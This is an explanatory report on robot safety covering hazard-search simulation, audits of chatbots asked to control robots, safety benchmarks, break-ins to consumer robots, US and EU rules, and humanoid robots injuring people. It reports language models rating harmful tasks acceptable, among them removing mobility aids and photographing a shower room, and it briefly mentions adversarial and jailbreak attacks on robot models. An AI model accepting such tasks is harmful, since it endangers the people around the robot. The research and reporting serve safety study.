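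The search method, Monte Carlo tree search, stores the results in a branching record of the movements tried. It returns most often to the branches with the best results but keeps trying new movements.

Huck and colleagues tested the method in six simulated workplaces, each with a deliberate safety flaw. People who had not helped to develop the method designed the workplaces, so that the hazards would not be too easy for it to find. The researchers ran the guided search and a random search ten times in each workplace, with up to 320 sequences per run:

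| Safety flaw | Average sequences needed, guided | Average sequences needed, random | Runs that missed the hazard, guided | Runs that missed the hazard, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An opening in the barrier is too close to the robot | 16.3 | 37.4 | 0 | 0 |
| A worker can walk around the sensor mat | 131.6 | 203.4 | 1 | 4 |
| The reduced speed is safe for the arms and upper body but not the head | 83.1 | 115.8 | 0 | 1 |
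| The robot stops too late after a worker enters | 14.9 | 28.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Entering one robot's zone does not stop the robot beside it | 69.4 | 174.3 | 0 | 2 |
| The speed limit ignores the weight of the object the robot carries | 24.6 | 71.1 | 0 | 0 |

The guided search missed the hazard in one of 60 runs, compared with seven for the random search. In the run that failed, the program kept returning to a collision below the force limit and never found the more forceful one. *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2020) reported a larger advantage for an earlier version of the method. Random search missed the hazard in 16 of 30 runs, while one variant of the guided search missed it in two runs and another missed it in one.

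Two of the flaws would also matter outside factories. A speed limit set for contact with an adult's chest may be too high for a child's face, and a limit set for an empty hand may be too high for a hand holding a full bottle.

#### Mistakes in the order of work

People also forget steps or do them in the wrong order. Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021), in *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation*, studied a worker who fetches parts for a robot arm while a driverless vehicle takes the finished ones away. The worker can walk to the other station, pick up a part, put it down or wait. There are 4<sup>6</sup> = 4,096 sequences of six such actions, but only 266 are possible, because the others include steps such as putting down a part the worker isn't holding.

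The program first simulates sequences that differ little from the correct one, counting each omitted, added, replaced or swapped action as one error. It then varies the walking speed and where the worker puts the part in the most dangerous sequences, to see whether the danger increases. A sequence counts as hazardous if it could lead to a collision with more than 70% of the permitted force.

With 500 simulations per test, the guided search found an average of 34 hazardous sequences, compared with 26.7 for random search. With 300 simulations, it had no advantage (16.9 against 17.2), although the hazards it found were closer to normal work (2.6 errors instead of 3.0). A second version of the guided search, which sometimes used simulations on less dangerous sequences, did worse than random search in both tests, so how well a search works depends on how it divides a limited number of simulations.

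#### Why finding nothing does not prove safety

One dangerous sequence shows that a workplace has a hazard, at least in the simulation. But a search that finds no dangerous sequences may have missed them, because 320 sequences are a tiny share of 2.8 trillion. Huck and colleagues say their method cannot guarantee safety and present it as an addition to other kinds of hazard analysis.

The simulated people's behaviour is also simple. They don't trip or suddenly grab the robot, and the worker who fetches parts never strays from the expected path. The simulation can raise false alarms because it counts fast contact as dangerous even if the robot is moving away from the person, so someone has to replay each case and judge whether it could really happen.

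The planted flaws were much easier to trigger than Koren and colleagues' wiggle would be if it were as rare as they assume. Random search needed about 28 to 203 sequences on average to find them. If only one movement in a billion triggered a punch, 320 random tries would have about a one in three million chance of finding it. A guided search could do better if near misses gave warning, for instance if the robot's hand moved faster as the visitor leaned further, but it would have no such signal if the model switched straight from a handshake to a punch.

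Testers can use the method without knowing how the robot works inside, and its developers expect it to be useful for systems that contain neural networks. It assumes that the robot always responds the same way to the same human movement. Some models that turn images into robot movement start from random numbers and can respond differently each time, so a tester would have to repeat each sequence many times.

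### What language models accept when someone simply asks

The comparable danger with a robot that takes instructions in words is that an ordinary request, with no jailbreak, leads it to do harm. The person asking may not know that the task is harmful, may word it badly, or may want to hurt someone. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) tested how four chatbots available in December 2023 responded to such requests.

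They told each chatbot that it controlled a robot with arms, could speak to people and would receive accurate descriptions of what the robot's cameras recorded. The chatbot then rated a list of tasks. In one version it rated only how difficult each task was, and in the other it also rated the task as acceptable or unacceptable. The researchers ran each version once. The list included ordinary chores, such as making coffee, and 31 harmful tasks, such as theft, blackmail and poisoning. Four of the harmful tasks were also impossible to do properly, for example identifying criminals among people entering a building. Azeem and colleagues report these numbers of failures:

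| Chatbot | Harmful tasks rated acceptable | Harmful tasks rated feasible | Impossible tasks rated feasible, both versions together |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8 | 17 | 6 |
| Copilot (GPT-4) | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| HuggingChat (Llama 2) | 10 | 13 | 4 |

Moving people's mobility aids into a corner without their permission was the only harmful task that all four models rated acceptable. This counts as inappropriate behaviour here, not aggression, but it can leave a person unable to move and might make them fall if they tried to reach a crutch. Azeem and colleagues cite wheelchair users who compare breaking their wheelchair to breaking their legs. Someone tidying a room could also innocently ask for the aids to be moved, so this task is probably the audit's best example of harm without an attacker.

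The chatbots more often accepted a harmful task when the request described the actions without naming the harm. All four rejected "sexual predation", but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted a task that involved regularly photographing a shower room. Some later attacks also used harmless wording, but Azeem and colleagues did not optimise their wording to get past a refusal.

*Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025), King's College London's press statement about the audit, describes the task most similar to the punch. Several models rated it "acceptable" or "feasible" for a robot to intimidate office workers by brandishing a kitchen knife. These ratings are very different, because a model could truthfully call the act feasible for a robot with a suitable arm and still refuse to do it.

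Azeem and colleagues treat "feasible" as a form of approval because a robot might attempt anything its model does not call impossible. That could be true of a planner that never considers whether a task is acceptable, but the acceptability ratings are better evidence of what the models would have approved. The feasibility counts come from a version of the test in which the models had no column for objecting to a task. When the researchers added an acceptability column, the share of wrong ratings across all tasks fell from about a fifth to an eighth.

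#### How much one failure proves

Under Azeem and colleagues' criteria, a model is unsafe for general use on a robot if it rates even one harmful task acceptable. They compare this to aircraft testing, where engineers would ground a plane if a critical part failed in a small number of early tests. One run is enough to judge a model unsafe by these criteria, but it can't show how often the model would give the same answer. Chatbots usually vary their answers, so a second run might have produced different totals.

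The criterion also depends on knowing which tasks are harmful. One test described a robot that shows someone a photo, asks for $200 and tells them everything will be safe if they pay. The researchers intended this as blackmail but note that the same words could describe a sale in an art gallery. A model that refused every ambiguous request would pass more of these tests but be less useful. ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted the most harmful tasks and were also the only two that never refused a harmless one.

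#### Descriptions of people

A robot can also behave inappropriately when the request is harmless. In separate tests, Azeem and colleagues measured how answers from GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B changed when only the description of a person was different. When choosing which of two hotel guests to help with luggage, GPT-3.5 favoured a white guest over one described as "African American", but favoured a guest described as "Black" over a white one.

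Few people would expect those two descriptions to have opposite effects. A receptionist's choice of word could therefore unintentionally change whom a robot helps. King's College London also reports that one model proposed showing "disgust" on a robot's face toward people identified as Christian, Muslim or Jewish. A visitor might find that threatening or merely insulting, and it would result from how the visitor was described, without anyone attacking the system.

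### From a rating to a robot's conduct

The audit tested language models without a robot. Before a robot could take away a wheelchair, its software would have to locate the wheelchair, have a function for moving it and get the plan past any guardrail. The person might also object or hold on to the wheelchair. A rating of "acceptable" therefore shows that the model's own judgement would not have stopped the plan, but not how often a robot would carry it out.

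In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a model controlling robot arms carried out harmful direct requests about as often as it had written commands for them in tests without an arm. This result may not extend to ratings in a table, which are further from movement than written commands are. A refusal is not conclusive either, because a model can refuse aloud and still write the command.

A robot that misidentifies objects could be more dangerous than its model's ratings suggest. The chatbots in the audit received accurate descriptions, but a real robot might mistake a folded wheelchair for an ordinary chair and move it, even if its model would refuse to touch a wheelchair.

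*From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, calls text-only safety tests a useful but limited reference for robots. In *EmbodiSafety*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that yes-or-no judgements do not adequately test whether a model understands hazards and decides safely. Their benchmark has 1,092 tasks about a single moment and 540 about situations that develop over time. The longer tasks could reveal that a model recognises a danger but responds too late, which a single rating can't show.

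### Tests on newer models

Google DeepMind has built two sets of tests, both called ASIMOV, that start from real accidents. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) presented the first in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. "Semantic safety" is their term for common-sense rules that a collision detector can't enforce, such as not pointing a knife at a person or not putting a soft toy on a hot stove.

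Some questions come from hospital injury reports. For others, software edits a photograph of a home or office to add a danger, such as a small child beside the robot, and generates instructions to go with it. The model classifies each instruction as undesirable or not, and the researchers compare its answers with people's judgements.

The best result was 84.3% agreement with people's judgement, from a model with a "constitution", a list of behaviour rules in ordinary language that the developer adds to the model's input. Automatically amending one such list raised agreement from 68.7% to 80.6%. The disagreements in the best result, almost one answer in six, can include harmless instructions that the model rejected, so they are not a measure of how often it would act harmfully. Some questions, such as whether a person should stand on the very edge of a chair, don't involve a robot.

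The second set covered more recent models. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested the GPT, Gemini and Claude models of September 2025 on 319 written scenarios, 287 short generated videos and 164 images. In the written scenarios, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. The top models were right less often about how an action would affect the danger (74%) and how severe an injury could be afterwards (66%).

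This difference matters for robots because a model can know that pills are poisonous and still choose a poor response to a child who has one in his mouth. Smaller models, the ones that can run quickly on a robot's own computer, mostly did worse.

Claude Opus 4.1's accuracy in recognising risks was 27% lower with video than with text, and GPT-5's was 40% lower. Jindal and colleagues also asked models and people to identify the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were within 0.75 seconds of people's on average, and within half a second in 56% of the videos. At the walking speed in Huck and colleagues' simulations, 1.6 metres per second, a person covers 1.2 metres in 0.75 seconds. Some of the error may come from the human answers, which had standard deviations of up to almost a second. But a robot would have to decide while the scene was still unfolding.

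The researchers used the images to test whether models respect a robot's physical limits. In one example, the model is told that the robot can't lift anything over 20 kg and has to point to the objects the robot can safely pick up. The models broke the stated limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. The researchers chose images that contained at least one unsuitable object, so the rate would probably be lower in ordinary rooms. Most such errors would lead to malfunctions rather than aggression, though a heavy box dropped by a robot can break someone's foot.

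All the models did better when they had more time to reason before answering. That would help a robot planning how to clear a table, but it would be much less useful to one that has to respond quickly to an outstretched hand.

None of these ASIMOV results shows whether the newer models would agree to threaten someone. Yeke and colleagues' tests without an attack are more like the audit, and in them the models rejected 88% to 98% of harmful instructions. In the audit, the 2023 chatbots rejected between 68% and 97% of the harmful tasks, so the lowest rejection rate now looks much higher, while the highest is about the same. This comparison is rough because the newer instructions were openly malicious, while many of the audit's tasks described only the actions. A fairer test of progress would give current models the original 31 tasks many times each, then have a robot attempt the tasks they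 accept, using an empty wheelchair and a blunt plastic knife.

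## Break-ins to robots already on sale

Koren and colleagues' handshake attack might require an intruder to alter joint coordinates inside the robot's software. An intruder with that access can often command the motors too, in which case they don't need to fool the model. They might still fool it if they had reached only part of the system, such as the connection to a remote server, or if they wanted the blow to look like the robot's own mistake.

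A manufacturer that thinks only about adversarial attacks may therefore overlook break-ins, which are easier to carry out and which adversarial training does not prevent. Research on humanoid robots has a similar imbalance. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety and fewer on cybersecurity.

### How much an intruder can control

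Someone who gets into an owner's account can usually do whatever the owner's app allows, such as steering the robot, watching through its camera or speaking through its loudspeaker. The robot's own software keeps running, so a vacuum cleaner might still stop at the top of a staircase.

If a flaw in a robot's wireless link lets an intruder run programs with full rights on the robot's computer, the intruder could switch off a guardrail, replace the learned model or move the motors directly. Only physical limits that the computer cannot change would still restrain the robot.

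An update server sends new software to every robot of a given type, so an intruder who controlled it and could make altered software pass as genuine could change the behaviour of all those robots at once. The three cases below involved accounts, wireless links and ordinary servers, and the published reports don't describe anyone taking over an update server.

### Vacuum cleaners that shouted slurs

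In May 2024, intruders took over Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuum cleaners in three US states. ABC News in Australia broke the story that October. In ABC's account, retold in the Tom's Guide article *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets*, one robot chased a dog around a Los Angeles home while the intruders shouted abuse through its loudspeaker. Five days later, a robot in El Paso shouted racial slurs at its owners until someone unplugged it.

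Another owner worried that the camera could have recorded him or his children undressed, and moved the robot to his garage. The robots should have played a warning sound when someone used the camera, but Cyber Daily reports that they did not. The number of robots the intruders had accessed was not known.

These intruders controlled the robots' movement, camera and speech, and used all three against people or their pets. Inappropriate and aggressive behaviour are hard to separate here, because racist abuse from a machine in one's own living room can easily feel threatening. The OECD's *Robot Vacuum Hacked to Hurl Racial Slurs* (2025), a computer-written entry in a database of AI incidents, classifies the abuse as harm that actually occurred.

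How the intruders got in remains unclear. According to the OECD entry, Ecovacs blamed credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords stolen from other services. Owners could have prevented this by using a different password for each service. But Android Authority's *Hackers turn robot vacs across the US into obscenity-yelling machines* (2024) reports that researchers had told the company about significant flaws in its robots and app, which better passwords would not have fixed.

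Researchers had demonstrated some of these flaws in August 2024. *Hackers can take over Ecovacs home robots to spy on their owners* (Paganini, 2024) describes a conference talk about the company's vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers, and reports that Ecovacs promised a fix. The talk was about spying, but the danger would be much greater if the same access also let someone steer a lawn mower, because a mower has blades.

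ABC journalist Julian Fell then took over a Deebot X2 with its owner's permission and the help of Dennis Giese, one of the researchers. TechRadar's *If you think your robot vacuum is watching you* notes that the attack required some skill but no physical access to the robot. The attack confirmed that an outsider could reach the camera, but did not establish that the intruders in the US had used the same method.

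### Full control of robot dogs and humanoids

On 20 September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published details of a flaw in the wireless set-up of four Unitree robots. The flaw let an intruder within wireless range take full control of the robot's computer. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes it as the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid platform, as far as the magazine knew.

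The four models were the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. Chen and colleagues taught an H1 to shake hands, and Robey and colleagues jailbroke a Go2 through its phone app. An attacker with full control would not need a deceptive handshake or a jailbreak. They would still need some skill to make a humanoid throw a punch without falling over, because the flaw only gives access to the computer and the attacker would have to supply the movement.

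The US standards institute NIST lists the underlying weakness as a cryptographic key built into the product. If all the robots share the key, anyone who learns it can use it against any of them. Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, records a severity of 7.3 out of 10, which counts as high. That score measures how serious the flaw is for a computer system, not how badly a robot could injure someone.

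The researchers' published demonstration only restarted a robot, but Makris said an attacker could also install a hidden program that sends out data and blocks software updates. Blocking updates would be particularly serious because the manufacturer could no longer repair the robot remotely. IEEE Spectrum describes no malicious use of the flaw.

Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May, but the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, nine days after the pair went public, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. Publication seems to have got a faster response than months of private messages, but it also exposed an unfixed flaw to potential attackers while people were using the robots. Nottinghamshire police in the UK had begun testing a Go2, and Makris said the force had ignored the researchers' attempts to warn it.

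### One owner and 7,000 robots

Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, was building an app to steer his DJI Romo vacuum cleaner with a game controller when he discovered that DJI's servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 other robots in 24 countries. He took his findings to The Verge, which first reported the story. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* reports that he could watch live video, switch on microphones and, by his own account, compile floor plans of strangers' homes. The robots' internet addresses also revealed their approximate locations.

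Reports describe the access to cameras and microphones in more detail than the control of movement. A social media post reproduced by Popular Science says the flaw also allowed someone to move the robots, which it numbers at over 10,000. TechRadar's *A simple hack gave the owner of a brand new DJI Romo* also says Azdoufal gained control of the machines. Neither article describes him driving one at a person.

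Azdoufal had used an AI coding assistant to work out how his robot communicated with the servers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, warns that such tools let people with less technical knowledge find and exploit flaws. A curious owner may now be able to carry out a break-in that once required an expert.

DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* says the company itself discovered the problem in late January, before two researchers reported it. DJI released fixes on 8 and 10 February 2026. But DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, points out that a company spokesperson told The Verge the flaw was fixed, and shortly afterward Azdoufal showed that thousands of robots were still sending him data. DJI had not yet installed the first fix on all its servers.

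By its own account, DJI found no evidence of misuse. It attributed the activity it observed "primarily" to researchers' testing, which leaves open that some had another source. DJI later paid an unnamed researcher $30,000 for one discovery, according to DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026), and by late February it had fixed a separate flaw in the PIN code that protects the camera.

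The break-ins differ in what people could do and what they actually did:

| Break-in | Who got in | Camera or microphone | Movement | What happened to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecovacs, May 2024 | Malicious intruders | Reached | Used to chase a dog | Racist abuse and loss of privacy |
| Ecovacs, October 2024 | A journalist, with the owner's permission | Reached | No movement toward a person reported | No harm reported |
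| Unitree, September 2025 | Security researchers | Within reach through full control | Within reach, but the demonstration was a restart | No harm reported |
| DJI, early 2026 | An owner who reported the flaw | Reached in thousands of homes | Reportedly within reach | No misuse found, according to DJI |

None of these accounts describes a physical injury. The Ecovacs attacks are still better evidence of danger in everyday life than most laboratory attacks, because strangers used people's own robots to abuse them at home. They are weak evidence of a risk of violence, because a robot vacuum has no arms and a person can usually step over it.

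### When thousands of robots fail together

An attacker who uses a printed patch or an altered gesture has to show it to each robot, even if all the robots run the same model and share its weaknesses. If that took ten minutes per robot, reaching 7,000 robots would take almost 1,200 hours, not counting travel or the difficulty of getting into people's homes. Azdoufal reached about as many from his own computer.

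Shared servers and keys also make harm rarer but more widespread when it occurs. Suppose each of 7,000 robots has a one in a thousand chance per year of being broken into. If the break-ins are independent, about seven robots are broken into in a typical year, and a year with even thirty is extremely unlikely. If all the robots depend on one server with the same yearly chance of a break-in, nothing happens in most years, but a break-in affects all 7,000.

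The average is seven robots a year in both cases, but the second is harder to prepare for. If one robot in a hundred had a person within reach at the time, an intruder could endanger 70 people at once. Several years without a break-in would also be weak evidence that the risk is low. If the yearly chance is one in a thousand, there is a 99% chance of no break-ins in ten years.

Attackers commonly use stolen credentials to break into cloud systems. Lichtenberg cites a survey by the security company Thales in which 67% of organisations that had suffered cloud attacks reported credential theft as a technique used against the systems that manage their cloud services. The survey covered businesses' computer systems rather than robots, but robot manufacturers use cloud servers too.

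An infection can also spread without a central server. Makris and Finisterre warned that one infected Unitree robot could automatically infect others within wireless range. If the number of infected robots doubled each day, there could be more than a thousand after ten days. The spread would depend on how often robots came near each other. Robots in separate houses might never do so, while those at a trade fair or in a rental company's warehouse could infect one another within minutes. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* adds that the spread would also depend on the robots' settings, whether their owners had installed fixes and how operators used the robots.

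A central server has the advantage that the manufacturer can repair it for everyone. DJI's customers did not have to do anything to receive its February fixes. A flaw in the robots themselves may persist for years if their owners never install an update.

### The US restriction on foreign-made robots

On 28 July 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that it treats as an unacceptable security risk. New models of listed devices cannot get the FCC authorisation that most electronic devices need before they can be imported or sold in the US.

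According to the National Law Review, the definition covers mobile machines that operate at a distance from a person and weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station. They must also have a sensor, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls functions such as navigation or remote commands. The definition is broad enough to include humanoids, robot dogs, and robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers that meet these conditions. It excludes connected vehicles, drones, medical devices and stationary industrial arms.

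The FCC's public notice (2026) quotes a national security determination by a group of government agencies that feared foreign-made robots could disrupt supply chains, collect data for foreign intelligence services, or let someone "remotely commandeer the robots". The National Law Review lists three incidents that the determination cites as evidence: the access to thousands of home robots in 2026, the 2025 Unitree flaw, and an April 2025 report of a possible backdoor in foreign-made robot dogs. Here "backdoor" means a hidden way into the robot's computer, not behaviour planted in a model.

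The evidence fits the US less well than it may seem. One passage in the National Law Review places the 7,000 robots in American homes, but TechSpot reports that the Romo was not available in the US, and Gizmodo had earlier said it was sold only in Europe. The three incidents also don't include the Ecovacs attacks, in which intruders did abuse people in American homes.

Constantin (2026), in *FCC bans foreign robots and inverters over China fears*, argues that the listing's real target is China, although the order applies to every foreign country. The law firm Morrison Foerster takes a similar view in *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*. Gokmen (2026) connects the restrictions to the Trump administration's efforts to strengthen American technology and bring manufacturing to the US. An industrial aim helps explain why the rule depends on where a robot is made, but it doesn't make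 the security concerns false.

The restriction has two main exceptions. The Department of War can approve a particular device or class of devices, and a robot is exempt from the listing if US-made components account for more than 65% of its value. That threshold rises to 70% in 2029.

The FCC's restrictions on new foreign robots don't affect robots that people already own, and an FCC fact sheet (2026) confirms that shops can keep selling models the agency authorised earlier. A notice quoted in Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* allows software updates, including security fixes, until at least 1 January 2029. A ban on updates would leave known flaws unfixed in robots in people's homes. Hardware changes to these robots need a separate waiver, which could delay repairs that can't be made through software alone.

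### The European rule on product security

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security requirements for connected products sold in the EU, wherever they are made. Manufacturers must assess the risks, sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. The Act also covers a manufacturer's remote servers if the product needs them for one of its functions, so it would apply to a flaw like the one in DJI's servers.

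The Act's reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026, including to products already on the market. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027. The 24-hour deadline might not have applied to DJI, because the Act counts a vulnerability as exploited only when a malicious actor has used it, and Azdoufal reported what he found.

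Security certificates don't guarantee that a robot is secure. DJI's *Your Home, Your Data, Your Control* lists several from 2025 for the Romo, including one under the EU's existing rules for radio equipment, but the company found its server flaw in January 2026. Testers who examine a robot and its app can miss a mistake in how the server checks ownership, especially if they use only one account. A better test would use two accounts and try to reach one owner's robot from the other owner's account.

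### Whether the country of manufacture matters

Moving a factory to the US would not have corrected the flaws in these cases. DJI's servers failed to check which robots belonged to Azdoufal, Unitree built a key into its products, and Ecovacs had a problem with reused passwords, faulty software or both. A company in any country can make such mistakes. A robot with enough American components could avoid the US listing even if every unit contained the same key. Storing data in the US does not guarantee its security either. TechSpot notes that DJI said it stored data on US servers, but Azdoufal gained access from Spain.

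The number of published flaws in Chinese robots is poor evidence that they are less secure than others. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot security company Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are available and affordable. Expensive robots that few researchers can buy may have similar flaws that nobody has found.

The case for a rule based on country is stronger if the danger comes from the manufacturer or its government. Mayoral-Vilches found that Unitree robots sent data to servers in China without notice to their owners. Makris has asked whether Unitree's security flaws are deliberate or careless, and the published evidence does not show which. A company can fix a careless mistake once someone reports it, but owners have little protection if the company itself misuses its update server.

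Even for this danger, where a robot is made is only a rough indicator of risk, because a factory's location does not determine who controls the software. Applicants for approval must also disclose their ownership, investors and supply chains, according to the law firm Fenwick. Requiring separate keys, independent tests of servers and owner control over updates would address the flaws more directly, wherever the robot was made.

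The European Act comes closer to such a requirement than the American listing does, but neither limits how hard a hijacked robot can hit someone. The force of a blow depends on the robot's weight, its speed and the physical limits that an intruder cannot switch off. These are mainly a matter for machinery safety law.

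## Reports of people hurt by robots in public and at home

Humanoid robots have hit several people in public since late 2025, mostly at dance and martial arts shows. The blows often looked like attacks, but in the best-documented case a staff member was controlling the robot remotely.

### A kick in a science museum

On 12 November 2025, a kindergarten class watched robots perform at the science museum in Xiangyang, China. The children stood in a circle around a humanoid robot made by Unitree. One girl's mother, who later watched the security footage several times, said the robot came closer under a staff member's control, took two steps forward, raised a leg and spun. Its foot hit the five-year-old girl in the mouth. She lost four milk teeth and needed three stitches. Her mother gave this account in 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026), a report by a Chinese newspaper's online news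 service.

The museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance and made a mistake with the controls. City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her* identifies the operator as a full-time employee of a contractor, Hefei Anda Exhibition Technology. Operator error is plausible, but the museum had an interest in blaming the operator because it held the contractor primarily responsible for safety. The contractor's representative had not been there and referred reporters to the museum's account.

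The family repeatedly asked for the operator's qualifications and training records, the robot's logs and an investigation report, but said nobody had provided any of them. The logs might have shown whether the operator selected the kick and where the robot was when the kick began. Local authorities told reporters that the robot had been in a test rehearsal, but that doesn't explain why a class of small children was standing around it. According to 羊城晚报's *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应* (2026), the parties settled in August 2026 without publishing the terms.

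If the museum is right, the learned model probably had little to do with the injury. A kick that hits a child is aggressive regardless of intent, but a robot that kicks on its operator's command has not malfunctioned.

### Blows at other shows

Performing humanoid robots hit spectators and a presenter in at least four more cases in 2026. The Chinese news magazine 中国新闻周刊 describes the cases in Chengdu and Xinjiang in *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应* (2026). Mint's *When humanoid robot fell during Kung Fu China demo* covers the one in Shaanxi, and a Russian technology site reports the one in Colombia in *Человекоподобный робот за $100 000 ударил человека, разбил стекло* (2026).

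| Place and date | Movement | Reported injury | What was in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shopping plaza in Chengdu, February | Left its planned path and walked into the crowd | Soft-tissue bruising to an elderly spectator, who fell | A planned route, which the robot left for unknown reasons |
| A show in Shaanxi, 21 March | Approached the audience and spun with its arms swinging | A blow to a boy's face | Apparently a dance routine |
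| An amusement park in Urumqi, Xinjiang, 1 June | Spinning kick | A blow to a boy's abdomen, not serious | Possibly an operator with a remote control |
| A livestream in Medellín, Colombia, 8 October | Swung an arm while dancing | A blow to the back of the presenter's head; he fell but had no serious injury | Apparently a dance routine |

The Xinjiang kick became famous, but "the exact cause of the kick was not established", according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536*. The entry describes the robot as likely a Unitree G1 and lists remote-control systems among those allegedly involved, so remote operation is possible but unconfirmed. The subtitle of Prada (2026), *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, claims that engineers considered the robot to be working "as intended", but the article doesn't quote or name any engineer.

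The operator may have started the kick at the wrong moment. The robot may have been playing a fixed routine that did not adjust for the audience, or it may have drifted from its starting position. All three would look much the same on video. NDTV reported that the boy's mother also complained that staff were slow to react. Staff would have had to react very quickly to prevent a kick that took a fraction of a second, but a faster reaction could have prevented another kick.

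The account of the Shaanxi blow has a similar problem. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026), another computer-written entry, attributes the blow partly to an AI malfunction and says the robot failed to detect the child and continued its routine. But a robot playing back a dance may not be checking for people at all, in which case its detection did not fail. In Medellín, the preliminary explanation was that the robot's spatial perception was too inaccurate at close range. The robot also smashed a glass display case, which suggests it was not reacting to the presenter in particular.

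The Chengdu case is the best evidence of a malfunction, because the robot left the path its operators had planned. A navigation error, a slip or an operator's mistake could have caused this, and it is unclear from the magazine article which one did.

These cases only partly support the 2021 warning. Koren and colleagues had to make a model replace a handshake with a punch, but a martial arts robot already performs kicks and can hurt someone just by performing one when a person is too close.

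### How a robot that is trying to stand up can hit someone

In February 2026, a G1 lost its balance while performing for a crowd in China. A man, apparently its operator, tried to hold it up. The robot fell and thrashed its arms and legs, hitting him in the nose. Futurism reported that the footage later shows him squatting on the ground with a nosebleed.

Eren Chen, who says he works for the competitor Booster Robotics, blamed the way Unitree had trained the robot, which he said had learned to do "whatever it takes to stand up after a fall". He called on Unitree to treat this as a high-priority safety problem.

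Such training uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out movements, usually in simulation, and receives points for the results. It gradually learns to make the movements that earn the most. A simple version of the score for getting up could be

score = Σ<sub>t</sub> (u<sub>t</sub> − c · e<sub>t</sub>)

where u<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the robot is standing at step *t* and 0 if it is not, e<sub>t</sub> is the effort it spends on getting up, from 0 to 1, and *c* is the price of effort. Suppose *c* is 0.1 and the controller makes 50 decisions a second for ten seconds, or 500 in all. A robot that swings its limbs with full force and gets up in two seconds earns 400 points for standing and loses 10 for effort, a total of 390. One that draws its limbs in and rises carefully, using a fifth of the effort for five seconds, gets 250 − 5 = 245. Training would therefore favour thrashing.

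Hitting someone does not lower this score. The simulation may not contain people, so the program cannot learn that a swinging leg can hurt them. The resulting movements look violent to a bystander, although the only goal is to keep the robot standing.

A developer could subtract points for hitting a person. If someone stood within reach in 10% of the simulated falls, and thrashing always hit them, the penalty would have to exceed 1,450 points for the careful method to score better on average. But a controller that measured only the robot's joints and tilt could not distinguish a fall next to a child from one in an empty room. The robot would have to rise slowly every time or use a sensor that detects people.

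These numbers are invented, and Unitree's actual scoring rules may include other terms. An employee of a competitor would not normally know those rules and would have an interest in criticising the product. However, Chen's explanation fits other footage, in which Futurism says falling G1s often, but not always, thrash. The operator's attempt to help may have made the thrashing worse, because a robot trained to get up by itself has not learned what to do when someone is holding it.

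The OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025) describes a similar problem during a test of a larger humanoid. The robot's movements knocked over the computer that controlled it, and only a complete power shutdown stopped them. The entry calls this an attack on an engineer, but attributes the movements to badly tuned software that was trying to rebalance the robot. Infobae's *Cinco casos en los que un robot atacó a un humano* (2026) describes what may be the same footage, in which the robot hangs from a hook while two technicians work nearby. A balance controller could work badly in that position because moving the robot's legs would not correct its tilt as it would on the ground.

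At a sports day in Xinjiang, a humanoid robot fell during a martial arts demonstration as children ran onto the field. Footage appears to show it attempting kung fu kicks after the fall, and performers nearby moved away. It may have been trying to stand, or it may have been continuing its routine. A robot that stopped its routine after a fall could still kick while trying to stand.

### Robots that copy, grip or roll

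A robot can also injure a person by copying that person's movements. In a test in China, a Unitree G1 that was copying a man's martial arts moves kicked him in the groin, according to the OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025). The cause is clearer than in most of the other cases. The robot copied the man's kick while he was close enough to be hit. More distance would have prevented the injury, even with the same software.

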